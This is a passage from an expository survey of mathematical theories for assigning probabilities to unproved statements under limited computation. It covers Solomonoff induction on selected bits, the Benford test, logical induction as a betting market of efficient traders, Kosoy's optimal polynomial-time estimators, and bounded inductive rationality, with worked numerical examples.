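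Hutter asked in 2004 whether M has this weakness, and *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) settled the question for deterministic patterns. The result concerns a normalised version of M, which redistributes the probability lost to stalling programs. Suppose a program reads any finite string and either predicts the next bit or abstains. If it makes infinitely many predictions on some infinite sequence and all are correct, then at those places normalised M assigns the right bit a probability that tends to 1, even if the other bits are arbitrary.

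The proof considers the programs that print the sequence so far and then the wrong bit.

1. We can compare their output with the pattern and cut each of them off at its first mistake, so the mistake acts as an end mark. Up to a constant factor, these programs therefore have no more weight than those that print exactly this string and stop.
2. Changing the last bit of a string changes the weight of the programs that print exactly that string and stop by at most a constant factor.
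3. On every infinite sequence, the programs that print exactly the first n bits and stop have a share of M that shrinks to 0 as n grows. Lattimore and colleagues take this from a result by four other mathematicians that was then unpublished.

The wrong bit's share of the probability therefore also shrinks to 0.

In mathematics, this result covers the sentences about addition scattered through the full theorem sequence of PA. A program can decide those sentences and decline to predict the rest, so the normalised M learns to predict which of them are theorems. The result doesn't cover a program that searches for a proof of each sentence and predicts a 1 if it finds a proof, because that program never gives an answer when there is no proof. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the result fails for such predictors. They also leave open how fast the normalised M learns, and whether it can learn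 patterns that hold only with a certain probability.

Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence in which every bit appears twice in a row, but without normalisation, M's probability for the second copy doesn't tend to 1. At some points, much of the remaining weight belongs to programs that are about to stall. Normalising solves the problem because these programs, rather than programs that print the wrong bit, account for the missing probability.

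Saarinen's master's thesis, *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (2025), studies a different failure. Solomonoff's convergence theorem holds with probability 1, so it allows exceptions. Hutter and Andrej Muchnik found in 2007 that for some versions of M, the predictions don't converge to 1/2 on some sequence that passes every computable test for fair coin tosses. Saarinen extends this to all computable laws of chance that keep the probability of each next bit at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. He also extends a 2015 result by Lattimore and Hutter that every universal mixture has such a sequence if we require both of its predictions, for 0 and for 1, to converge. The proof of this second result shows that the sum of the two predictions doesn't converge to 1, so it doesn't establish that the normalised M fails.

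Saarinen chooses the sequences in the thesis by comparing M's probabilities with the true ones at each step, and he calls them adversarial. He suggests that M may still be a good standard for tasks without an adversary. Random data would produce such a sequence with probability 0, so the results matter little for ordinary statistics. But mathematical sequences are not random draws, so a guarantee that holds "with probability 1" need not hold for any particular one.

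Garrabrant argued that M's success with selected bits comes from which hypotheses it contains, not from the Bayesian way of combining them. If we added an uncomputable "insider" to M, the mixture would fail like the small one above. cousin_it asked whether this was an objection to Bayesian reasoning in general. Garrabrant agreed that it was, but only to using it when the prior assigns probability 0 to the real world.

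This reply is correct. If the true sequence has a weight of 1/1,000 in the mixture, the total loss is at most about 10 bits, so the mixture can't keep making the same mistake on the even bits. But in arithmetic, a computable reasoner can't give the true sequence positive weight, because any computable prior gives the completions of PA probability 0. It needs another way to give a hypothesis credit for the questions it answers well. Logical induction, the subject of the next section, does this with traders that bet only on sentences they choose.

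### Guessing with a time limit

M can ignore running time, but a practical method has to answer before it has finished calculating. One natural approach, modeled on Solomonoff's, is to draw programs at random, give them random coin flips, discard those whose outputs disagree with the answers calculated so far, and predict with the rest. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015) describes a case in which this approach converges to the wrong probabilities.

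The example starts with a function f whose values are 0 or 1. Computing f(n) takes about 2ⁿ steps, and no faster method predicts f(n) better than a coin that gives a 1 with probability 1/3. The sequence E is defined as follows.

- At even positions, E(2k) = f(2k).
- At odd positions, E(2k + 1) is 1 if exactly one of f(2k + 1) and f(10ᵏ) is 1, and 0 otherwise.

A predictor has n² steps to predict position n. At a large even position it can't calculate f, so it should assign probability 1/3 to a 1. At an odd position, the probability that exactly one of the two values is 1 is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

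For k = 3, the odd position is 7, and E(7) depends on f(7) and f(1000). A program has 49 steps to guess E(7), but calculating f(7) takes 128. By position 1000 it has a million steps, which is enough to calculate f(7) but far too few to calculate f(1000). If its guess for E(7) was right, then E(1000) equals that guess when f(7) is 0 and is the opposite when f(7) is 1.

A program that uses this rule is right about E(1000) whenever it was right about E(7), so it gambles only once on the two positions. A program that makes a fresh guess with probability 1/3 gambles twice, and over many such pairs it loses almost all its weight. The programs that keep their weight therefore copy or reverse their old guesses, and the method gives E(1000) and later positions like it a probability of 4/9 or 5/9 of being 1. The correct probability is still 1/3, because a guess made before anyone knew f(7) contains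 no information about f(1000).

Garrabrant and colleagues turned the demand for reasonable guesses into a precise test. Benford's law says that in many collections of numbers, the first digit is a 1 with frequency log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1% of the time. The powers of 3 provably follow it. One such power is 3↑↑↑3, a tower of 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below. Nobody is likely ever to learn its first digit. If we have to give a probability that it is a 1, 0.301 seems the only sensible answer.

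A program that runs within a given time limit passes the Benford test if the probability it assigns to "the first digit of 3↑...↑3 with n arrows is a 1" tends to log₁₀ 2 as n grows. The test assumes that these first digits follow Benford's law, which Garrabrant and colleagues consider likely but do not prove.

One could pass by writing 0.301 into the program, so they also define a general test. It uses classes of sentences that a fast program can recognise and that set theory can prove or disprove. The truth values in each class look like tosses of a coin with some bias p, in that no fast program can select a part of the class where the frequency of theorems differs from p by more than chance would allow. The permitted deviation among the first m selected sentences shrinks roughly like 1/√m, with more leeway for longer selecting programs. To pass, a reasoner must assign probabilities that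 tend to p on every such class.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that passes the test. For each candidate probability, it goes through every short, fast program Y that accepts the sentence in question. For each Y, it looks for another such program X for which the candidate is close to the fraction of theorems among the sentences that both programs accept and the proof search has already settled. Suppose there are 10,000 such sentences, and 3,010 are theorems. The candidate 0.3 is off by 0.001, and multiplying by √10,000 gives a score of 0.1. The candidate 0.5 scores 19.9. The algorithm divides these scores by a factor that grows with the length of Y, penalises long programs X, and chooses the candidate whose worst score over all Y is lowest. In effect, it looks for a simple reference class and checks that no simple subclass would give a different answer.

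The method avoids the error in Garrabrant's example because it counts settled answers and never rewards a program for agreeing with its own earlier guess. It is far too slow to use, because its running time for sentence number N is about N⁴ log T times the original time limit T. Garrabrant and colleagues also did not try to make its probabilities satisfy the probability axioms, even in the limit. The algorithm estimates each sentence's probability from that sentence's own reference classes, so the probabilities of a sentence and its negation are not generally guaranteed to add up to 1.

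## Logical induction

The algorithm for the Benford test gives reasonable probabilities to sentences whose proofs are out of reach, but it doesn't make those probabilities consistent with one another. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016, revised 2020) obtains both properties from a single requirement. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a betting market, and requires that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits at those prices while risking only a limited amount. The classic Dutch book argument requires a bettor to avoid every certain loss, even one that only a logically omniscient bookmaker could arrange. The requirement in *Logical Induction* covers only bookmakers that are reasonably fast programs, and it allows the reasoner to lose any finite sum to each one.

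### A market in sentences

The market gets its theorems from a deductive process, a program that outputs a finite list of sentences each day and never withdraws one. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

The reasoner is also a program. Each day it posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence, and it has to buy and sell shares at that price. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75%.

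A trader is a program that outputs an order each day, specifying how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. The order can depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but it must depend on them continuously, so that a tiny change in price never causes a jump in the number of shares. The trader's running time on day n must be polynomial in n. This limit was chosen partly for convenience, and a stricter one would produce a cruder reasoner that runs faster.

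Many sentences are never proved or refuted, so we need a way to value shares that may never pay out. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence and respects the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not". We rule out a world once we can show with a truth table that it contradicts the published theorems. A trader's holdings have a definite value in each remaining world. Many of these worlds are logically impossible, as in Hacking's approach, but we can identify them only through further proofs.

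For example, let EVEN be the sentence that the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and ODD the sentence that it is odd. Suppose EVEN costs 30 cents a share and ODD costs 50. The market's only trader adds the two prices and buys one share of each sentence for every dollar by which the total falls short of $1. (If the total is above $1, it sells by the same rule.) The shortfall is 20 cents, so the trader buys 0.2 shares of each for 16 cents altogether.

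| EVEN | ODD | Value of the shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 40 cents | +24 cents |
| true | false | 20 cents | +4 cents |
| false | true | 20 cents | +4 cents |
| false | false | nothing | −16 cents |

At first all four worlds are possible, and the trader could lose its 16 cents. Suppose the prices never change, and on day 10 the deductive process publishes "exactly one of EVEN and ODD is true". By day 9, the trader's worst possible loss has grown to $1.44. From day 10, only the worlds in the middle two rows remain, and in both the trader has gained 4 cents for every day of trading. By day 1,000 it is $40 ahead in both.

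A trader exploits the market if its possible net worth, over all days and the worlds remaining on each day, is bounded below but not above. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits the market.

The definition tests prices against only one deductive process, so a programmer can build knowledge of that process's future output into the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on any finite number of days. A programmer could therefore look up a million theorems that the process will output over the next thousand years and set their prices to $1 until then. The result would still meet the criterion, but those prices would come from the programmer's foreknowledge, much as with the universal machine that has a built-in table of theorems. The algorithm below takes the deductive process as an input and meets the criterion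 for whichever process we supply. This stronger property seems a better standard, because memorising one list of theorems isn't enough to meet it.

The criterion also rejects some prices that look perfect. A program can decide every sentence about addition, so it could price every theorem about addition at exactly $1 from the start. Suppose that on day n, a trader sells n shares of a theorem that is too long for that day's list. If the theorem is true, the trader pays back exactly what it received. But in some world not yet ruled out, the theorem is false and the trader is n dollars ahead. The trader's possible net worth has no upper limit and never falls below zero, so it exploits the market. The rejection seems to be a side effect of valuing shares in worlds not yet ruled out, rather than a sign of a fault in the prices.

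### Setting the prices

On each day n, Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm simulates the traders and looks for prices at which they can't gain.

1. It takes the first n entries from a list of all efficient traders. A program can produce this list by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit, and ignoring the orders of any program that runs over its limit.
2. It caps the traders' losses. For each trader and each whole number of dollars b, it creates a version that scales down any order that could bring the total loss above b in a remaining world. An order mentions only finitely many sentences, so the algorithm can check every combination of their truth values.
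3. It merges all these versions into one trading firm, in which the version of trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b).
4. It searches for prices at which the firm's order for the day gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Consider a rule that raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the firm wants to buy, or lowers it by the number it wants to sell, but never moves it above 1 or below 0. This rule turns any list of prices into another list, and it is continuous because the orders are. By the theorem, it leaves at least one list unchanged. At those prices, the firm has no net order for a sentence unless it is buying at $1 or selling at $0, and neither trade can make money in any world.

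In the market with EVEN and ODD, the rule changes the prices from 30 and 50 cents to 50 and 70. These add up to $1.20, so the trader sells 0.2 shares of each, and the rule returns the prices to 30 and 50. If the rule were repeated, the prices would never settle, although any two prices that add up to $1, such as 40 and 60 cents, are stable. The algorithm therefore tries lists of fractions as prices, one list at a time, until it finds one that is close enough to stable.

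Without continuity, stable prices might not exist. A sentence can be constructed to be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys this sentence below 50 cents and sells it otherwise will trade at every price. A continuous order that is positive at low prices and negative at high ones must be zero at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if there is one such sentence for each day, its price on that day tends to 50 cents. The earlier argument about the program d, which does the opposite of what a computable probability predicts, implies that some large error is unavoidable. Here the price is about 50 cents away from the truth, but no efficient trader can predict in which direction.

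No trader exploits these prices. The firm can't lose more than $2, which is the sum of all the budgets multiplied by their weights, and it can't gain more than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = $1. The firm owns a fixed share of each version of a trader, so if one version made unlimited profits, the firm would too. More precisely, trader k with budget b can never be more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars ahead.

With a budget of $1, this limit is $6,144 for trader number 10 but about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars for trader number 100. Making 10 cents a trade, trader 100 could profit from the same mistake almost 10³² times before reaching the limit. The limit is this large partly because the weights were chosen for convenience, and weights that shrink like 1/k² would make it much smaller. But it must still grow with the trader's number if infinitely many traders share a finite amount of money.

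The algorithm is also extremely slow. If the firm trades in only ten sentences and prices are in whole cents, there are about 10²⁰ lists to try, and the number of sentences keeps growing. Garrabrant and colleagues call their solution "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as an answer to how an agent should assign something like probabilities to unproved statements.

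### Theorems priced ahead of their proofs

Suppose a program can write down the nth sentence of a list in time polynomial in n, and every sentence on the list is a theorem of PA. The first main result about learning mathematics is that the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1, however long the proofs are.

To prove this, suppose instead that the price is below 90 cents on infinitely many days, and consider the following trader.

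1. It waits for a day n on which the nth sentence costs less than 90 cents, and buys one share.
2. It waits until the deductive process has published enough to make the sentence true in every remaining world. The share is then worth $1, a profit of at least 10 cents.
3. It starts again with a later sentence.

This trader never has more than 90 cents at risk, and its profits grow without limit, so it exploits the market. That contradicts the criterion. From some day on, the price must therefore stay at 90 cents or more, and the same argument works for 99 cents or any other price below $1. (A proper trader replaces the sharp cut-off at 90 cents with a gradual one.)

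The trader consists of a program that writes sentences, a maximum price and a way of following the published theorems. It holds no proofs, and when it buys a share, there may be no proof of that sentence anywhere in the market. It also works without any evidence that its list is reliable. The firm contains another trader that buys "1 + 1 = 3", "1 + 1 = 4" and so on by the same method and loses its budget. The deductive process separates the two after they have placed their bets.

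This answers the argument that a predictor can only learn a theorem if it contained the proof from the start. A logical inductor starts with access to a proof search, and proofs of the early theorems on the list determine which traders make money. But its price for a later theorem can be close to $1 long before the search reaches a proof of it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the next ones.

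How far the prices can be ahead of the process depends on the length of the proofs. If the nth theorem needs a proof of 2ⁿ characters, the process publishes the 50th theorem after about 10¹⁵ days, but the result concerns its price on day 50. Pairing sentence n with day n is somewhat arbitrary, because the result also applies to every second theorem, or to theorem number n². Another result is that once the prices reflect such a pattern, they continue to do so on later days.

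However, "tends to" leaves open whether the 50th theorem comes early or late in the learning. If the proof of the nth theorem has 2ⁿ characters, a trader that buys theorem 10 on day 10 has to wait until day 1,024 for its profit. If it then buys theorem 1,024, its next profit arrives on day 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with more than 300 digits, so it corrects the prices very slowly. Garrabrant and colleagues note that cleverer traders would profit faster, for instance by holding shares in several theorems at once, but the result doesn't limit how long the learning can take.

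Prices can also reflect a relation between sentences before any of them has been proved. Suppose that an efficient program lists pairs of sentences, and PA proves that exactly one sentence in each pair is true. On day n, the two prices of the nth pair add up to nearly $1. The trader from the EVEN and ODD example enforces this without determining whether any given digit is even or odd. Likewise, if PA proves that exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices eventually add up to about $3, even if new theorems move the individual prices.

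A trader can specialise, because it only needs to bet on sentences where it has an advantage. This is how logical induction deals with the sequence in which every even bit is a 1 and the odd bits follow no computable rule. A trader that buys only the even bits doesn't lose money when another trader does well on the odd ones. (The normalised M also learns such patterns, and *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) gives upper bounds on how quickly it does.)

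### Sentences that look random

For some lists of sentences, one can at best know how often they are true. Suppose the nth sentence is the claim that a particular digit of π is a 7, where the Ackermann function gives the digit's position, which soon becomes astronomically large. An efficient program can write these sentences down, but nobody knows a fast way to tell whether each one is true.

Garrabrant and colleagues call a list of sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every efficient way of selecting infinitely many of them, the fraction of selected sentences that are true tends to p. The selection may use the market prices. For such a list, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p. Roughly, the proof is that if the price were too low infinitely often, a trader could buy on those days and profit on average. These digits of π are plausibly pseudorandom in this sense, though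 this is unproved. If they are, the price of each "this digit is a 7" is about 10 cents until the deductive process settles it.

How random a sequence looks depends on how much time one has to compute. Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)*, a guide to the paper, imagines someone wondering whether 67,867,967 is prime. About one number in 18 of that size is prime. Once they rule out 2, 3 and 5 as factors, the probability rises to about one in five. A trader with time polynomial in n can do better, because it can test whether n is prime. A logical inductor's price for "n is prime" on day n therefore approaches the right answer rather than the frequency of primes.

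Good probabilities are harder to define when sentences come in blocks. Suppose the first block contains one sentence, the second ten, the third a hundred and so on, and the sentences in each block are all true or all false, depending on one unpredictable digit. Someone who can't predict the digits should give each sentence a probability of 1/2 before its block starts to resolve. Yet the tenth block contains a billion sentences, so that person will have given a probability of 1/2 to a billion sentences that were all true or all false. The share of true sentences so far never settles down, so the prices have no frequency to match. Garrabrant and colleagues extend the result to this case by considering only selections that don't take many sentences from a block until the previous block has resolved. If the digits are unpredictable, the prices tend to 50 cents.

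The paper lists 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner with limited logical knowledge. The algorithm was designed to have only two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit, and ten others follow. Garrabrant and colleagues take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is. It is evidence, but the ten properties are not independent successes. Most of them mean that the market eventually stops making a certain kind of mistake if an efficient program can describe it, and the criterion comes close to assuming this.

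### Where the prices settle

The price of every sentence converges. If a price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high one, gaining at least 20 cents each time while risking no more than 40. The troll in the previous section could move a Bayesian's belief up and down forever by choosing which theorems to prove. A computable troll can still make a logical inductor's prices swing for a while, but the swings must die out because traders would profit from endless ones.

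The limiting prices are coherent, meaning that they obey the probability axioms even for sentences that PA can't settle. Suppose that PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B, and that the prices of A and B are 20 and 30 cents. A trader buys ten shares of each for $5. Once the deductive process has published "A or B", at least one of the two sentences is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10 together, even though neither A nor B is ever proved. The trader could repeat this every day, so a logical inductor can't let such prices persist.

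If PA neither proves nor refutes a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. If the price tended to 0, a trader with one dollar could exploit the market by buying one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, and so on. It would accumulate an unlimited number of shares for less than $1 in total. Because PA doesn't refute the sentence, the sentence is true in some remaining world, where each share is worth $1. A similar trader that sells shares keeps the limit below 1.

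If PA doesn't refute a sentence, its limiting price is also at least C × 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a positive constant that is the same for all sentences. This bound is higher for simpler sentences, so a short undecided sentence can't end up with a negligible probability unless C is tiny.

These results apply to the consistency of PA. If PA is consistent, the price of "PA is consistent" has a limit strictly between 0 and 1. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of at most f(n) characters leads to a contradiction" tends to 1.

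### Goldbach's conjecture on the market

The same split appears with Goldbach's conjecture. Let Gₙ say that every even number from 4 up to a tower of n 10s is a sum of two primes. A tower of two 10s is ten billion, and a tower of three is far beyond the record for checking the conjecture, 4 × 10¹⁸. If the conjecture is true, PA proves each Gₙ, because a finite calculation would confirm it. Since the sentences are also easy to write down, the price of Gₙ on day n then tends to 1, even though no computer will ever complete the calculation for n = 3 or above.

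The price of the conjecture itself, however, tends to 1 if PA proves it and to 0 if it is false, since PA can then verify a counterexample. If the conjecture is true but PA can't prove it, the price tends to a limit strictly between 0 and 1, whereas M's confidence that the run of confirmed instances never ends would tend to 1.

To see why no trader corrects this, suppose the price settles at 70 cents. If a trader keeps buying, its shares will never be worth $1 in every remaining world. Some worlds always remain in which each Gₙ is true but the conjecture is false, because its only counterexamples are "numbers" beyond all the ordinary ones. The trader's losses in those worlds grow without limit, so buying the conjecture is not a safe way to make money, even though it is true.

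A logical inductor can also distinguish between some conjectures that M can't, such as Goldbach's conjecture and the claim that π(x) is always less than li(x). PA can refute the second, since a counterexample exists and a calculation could verify it, so the limiting price of that claim is 0. The deductive process may output a short proof in the style of Littlewood's long before any search could reach the counterexample.

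These results do not determine what probability a logical inductor would give to Goldbach's conjecture on a particular day. The results about day n concern infinite sequences of sentences, and for a single sentence the theory constrains only the limit. We could set the probability of the conjecture to 0 for the first billion days and still have a logical inductor. Nor can a program calculate, for every sentence and every degree of accuracy, a day by which the probability is that close to its limit. Such a program would let us compute the limiting probabilities, which is impossible because they are coherent and no coherent probabilities over the sentences of arithmetic are computable. For someone who wants to know how likely Goldbach's conjecture is today, this is the most serious weakness of the theory.

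### Observed bits and the comparison with M

A logical inductor can also predict observations. We add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language, where b₇ means that the seventh observed bit is a 1. These symbols don't appear in the axioms. When the seventh bit arrives, the deductive process outputs either "b₇" or "not b₇".

Before any bits arrive, the limiting prices already give a probability to every string. For example, P∞(101) is the limiting price of "b₁ and not b₂ and b₃". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P∞ dominates M, so there is a constant C > 0 such that

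P∞(x) ≥ C · M(x) for every string x.

A trader guided by M shows why. It spends one dollar in total, and only on strings that cost less than a thousandth of their value under M. It can approximate M's values from below, so it can eventually recognise such strings. Its shares pay more than $1,000 on average over all possible sequences, weighted by M, so they must pay more than $1,000 on at least one sequence. That sequence is always true in some remaining world, because the theorems of PA do not constrain the observed bits.

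If no constant C were small enough, the trader could set aside 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 dollars and so on for strings that cost less than 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on of M's value. It would exploit the market by spending one dollar in total for possible payoffs of at least 2, 4, 8 dollars and so on.

P∞ dominates M, so M's guarantee for computable sequences also holds for P∞. M does not dominate P∞, because of the completions of PA.

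1. Let the nth observed bit stand for the nth sentence of arithmetic. A program can list the statements "bₙ" for every sentence that PA proves and "not bₙ" for every sentence that PA refutes. If PA is consistent, all these statements can be true together.
2. For any consistent list of this kind, the probability that P∞ gives to the first m statements together never falls below some fixed ε > 0, however large m is. (Garrabrant and colleagues call this property uniform non-dogmatism.)
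3. So for every N, the N-bit strings that agree with PA's verdicts on the first N sentences have a total probability of at least ε under P∞. Under M, the total for the same strings tends to 0.
4. Once M's total is below ε/1,000, at least one of these strings is over 1,000 times as probable under P∞ as under M. The same is true for any other factor.

The difference comes from how programs can approximate the two functions. A program can approach M's values from below, so it can use random bits to produce strings with M's probabilities. But no randomised program prints a completion of PA with positive probability. A program can also approach the values of P∞, but its estimates may go up or down, so it can't use them to generate strings in the same way.

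Only the limiting prices have this advantage over M. The prices on any given day are computable, so Putnam's diagonal argument applies to a predictor that uses the prices of day n to predict the nth bit. The sequence that defeats this predictor is computable, but computing it takes far more time than any trader has.

Logical induction doesn't supply the computable prior over arithmetic that Putnam hoped for, because its prices are fully coherent only in the limit. Mercier and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the literature still lacks a fully satisfying framework for studying computable priors over languages like that of arithmetic.

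### How far the prices follow Bayes' rule

When the deductive process publishes a new theorem, the algorithm runs the traders again and searches for new prices, rather than conditioning the previous day's prices on the theorem. In their 2017 summary of the theory, Garrabrant and colleagues call this way of updating "not very transparent" and say a more principled account of the individual steps may exist.

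Logical induction is still connected to Bayes' rule in the long run. For any sentence B that PA doesn't refute, one can set a new price for A each day by dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of B, which is how Bayesians find the probability of A given B. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these new prices form a logical inductor for PA with B as an extra axiom. Early ratios can exceed 1 because the prices may not yet reflect the rule that "A and B" can't be more probable than B. For example, "A and B" may cost 12 cents and B only 1 cent, a conditional probability of 1,200%, so the definition caps the ratio at 1.

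A Bayesian's current probability also equals the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. Logical inductors acquire a version of this property. For an efficiently generated list of sentences, the price of the nth sentence on day n comes close to the market's estimate of its price on some later day. If a rise in the price were predictable, traders would buy now and push the price up immediately.

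These results don't determine how a single proof should change a price. In the previous section's example, a proof that A implies B lowered the probability of A more under conditioning than under Eisenstat's method. A logical inductor could respond in either way, or raise the price of A for a while. Garber objected that Good's changing probabilities leave too much open, and his objection also applies to how a logical inductor responds to any one discovery. Logical induction improves on Good's proposal by adding a standard that the whole series of changes must meet.

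A variant called a universal inductor is closer to Bayes' rule. On each day it has a proper probability distribution over infinite bit sequences, whereas an ordinary logical inductor is guaranteed to have coherent probabilities only in the limit. It starts from an empty deductive process, with no axioms. To apply it to arithmetic, we let each bit stand for a basic sentence and condition the distribution for day n on the theorems of PA proved by then. Conditioning the same distributions on the theorems of set theory produces a logical inductor for set theory.

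This doesn't make the inductor vulnerable to the troll again, because its distribution also changes from day to day. The limiting distribution of a universal inductor gives the theorems of PA a positive joint probability, whereas a fixed computable prior gives them a joint probability of 0, so conditioning that prior on more and more of them can go wrong forever.

Like M, a universal inductor is not unique, since it depends on choices such as the order of the traders. Any two versions of M dominate each other, but when universal inductors were first proposed, it was an open question whether the limits of any two universal inductors also dominate each other.

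## Estimating mathematical facts from limited computation and partial arguments

The logical induction criterion hardly constrains the probability of any one sentence on any one day. One alternative is to judge a reasoner by its average error over many similar questions, and another is to judge it by the rewards it earns. A third is to work out what the available arguments about a single conjecture support when none of them is a proof.

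### The smallest average error

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, starts with an example in which a car passes with the number plate 7614829 and a friend offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number is not prime. The estimate works as it did for 67,867,967 in the previous section. About one number in 16 of this size is prime, and ruling out 2, 3 and 5 as factors raises the chance to about 24%. (Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22%.) The bet is worth taking because the estimated chance that the number is prime is above 1/11, although the number is in fact 271 × 28,099.

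This reasoning treats the plate as a typical number of its size. It would be a mistake if the friend had made up the number by multiplying two primes. Kosoy therefore defines a problem as a yes-or-no question together with a probability distribution over the inputs of each size k. An estimator P is a program that runs in time polynomial in k and outputs a number for each input x. Let answer(x) be 1 for yes and 0 for no. P is optimal if, for every other program Q that runs in polynomial time,

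average of (P(x) − answer(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − answer(x))² + ε(k),

where ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every other power of 1/k. The averages are over random inputs of size k.

Like a logical inductor, an optimal estimator must eventually be almost certain whether a number is prime, because a fast program can test this. Nobody knows a fast way to tell whether a number has an even number of prime factors, counted with repetition, as in Pólya's conjecture. Always answering 1/2 to this question gives an average squared error of 0.25. A better program divides out all prime factors below a million and tests whether the remaining factor is prime. If it is, the program can count the factors and answer correctly, and otherwise it answers 1/2. By a standard estimate, this settles about 1.1% of random 1,000-digit numbers and lowers the error to 0.247. Dividing out primes up to a billion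 would settle about 1.6%.

Raising the limit always improves the estimates a little, and by more than ε(k) allows, so no fixed limit of this kind gives an optimal estimator in the strict sense. Kosoy's existence theorems use a looser allowance that covers any gain from a polynomial increase in resources. With this allowance, an optimal estimator exists whenever a fast program can generate random questions together with their answers, or with estimates of the answers that are right on average.

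1. It generates a large sample of questions with answers.
2. It runs every program up to a certain length on the sample, with a time limit.
3. It picks the program with the smallest total squared error and runs it on the question at hand.

If the maximum length is 20 bits, there are about two million programs to try, and Kosoy's construction uses 20⁴ = 160,000 sample questions. The question about prime factors meets the condition because fast methods exist for generating random numbers that are already factored. The estimator learns only from the examples, so it needs no theorems about primes.

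If estimators may use advice, a short string supplied for each size k, then every problem has an optimal estimator. The advice specifies the best program of limited length, and may be uncomputable.

Optimal estimates behave much like probabilities. Suppose P outputs about 0.3 for a sizeable share of the questions, and the correct answer to half of those is yes. Another estimator could run P and replace every 0.3 with 0.5, which would lower the average squared error on those questions by 0.2² = 0.04. P would then not be optimal, so optimal estimators must be well calibrated. Kosoy also proves, under suitable conditions, that estimates for mutually exclusive properties add up, that estimates for independent properties multiply, and that any two optimal estimators for the same problem differ very little on average. Optimal estimators also have a counterpart to conditional probability. It can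 even be used to estimate what would be likely if a number had a property it actually lacks, provided the lack is hard to detect. Ordinary logic gives no useful answer to such a question, because a contradiction implies everything.

The theory breaks down when there is only one question of each size. Suppose question k is whether the 10ᵏth digit of π is a 7. One simple estimator always answers 0 and another always answers 1, so for each k one of them has no error. An optimal estimator must do nearly as well as both, so its error must shrink to 0. If no fast program can compute these digits, then no optimal estimator without advice exists, even though 1/10 seems the obvious answer. To get 1/10, we have to ask about a random digit from a large range.

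Kosoy's theory applies even less directly to a single conjecture. Kosoy thinks a probability for "7614829 is prime" has a clear meaning because we know in advance how long it would take to settle a bet on it. The meaning is much less clear for the conjecture that there are no odd perfect numbers (numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3), because nobody knows when a bet on it could be settled. One could include Goldbach's conjecture in a distribution over similar conjectures, but the estimate would then depend on the choice of distribution, which the theory takes as given.

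### Hypotheses that promise rewards

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, judge estimates by the decisions that go with them. An agent faces a long series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, states the reward it expects, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what rewards the other options would have given. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The promise works somewhat like a bid for control of the decision. The agent has to meet two requirements.

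1. In the long run, its average estimate must not exceed its average reward.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. It must follow the recommendation in some test rounds, and the rewards in those rounds must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

For example, suppose the agent can choose each day between a sure payment and a bet that pays $1 if a certain remote binary digit of π is 1. The sure payment alternates between 30 and 60 cents, and the agent can't predict the digits better than a coin toss.

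- The hypothesis "take the sure payment" promises exactly what it delivers. Its tests never show a shortfall, so from some day on the agent's estimate must be at least the sure payment.
- The hypothesis "bet on the digit" promises 49 cents and delivers 50 on average. The agent can't keep rejecting it either, so its estimate must eventually be at least 49 cents every day. The same is true for a promise of 49.9 cents, and so on up to 50.
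- A hypothesis that promises 90 cents from the digit falls short by 40 cents per test on average. The agent may reject it, provided it keeps testing it now and then.

The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least 50 cents on one day and 60 on the next, an average of 55. The first requirement means it must also earn at least that much on average. To do this, it must bet on the digit on nearly all the 30-cent days and take the sure payment on nearly all the 60-cent days, so in effect it has learned to value the digit at 1/2.

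The theory also covers rewards that depend on the agent's own program. Suppose one option pays 50 cents for certain, and the other pays $1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and nothing if it doesn't. A logically omniscient agent that always takes the better option would know its own choice in advance, and would then have to make the opposite one. The program d relies on the same trick. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent avoids the contradiction because it only has to learn from the rewards it receives. The hypothesis that recommends the first option correctly predicts 50 cents every time, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 50 cents. To earn that much on average, the agent must take the sure payment almost every time.

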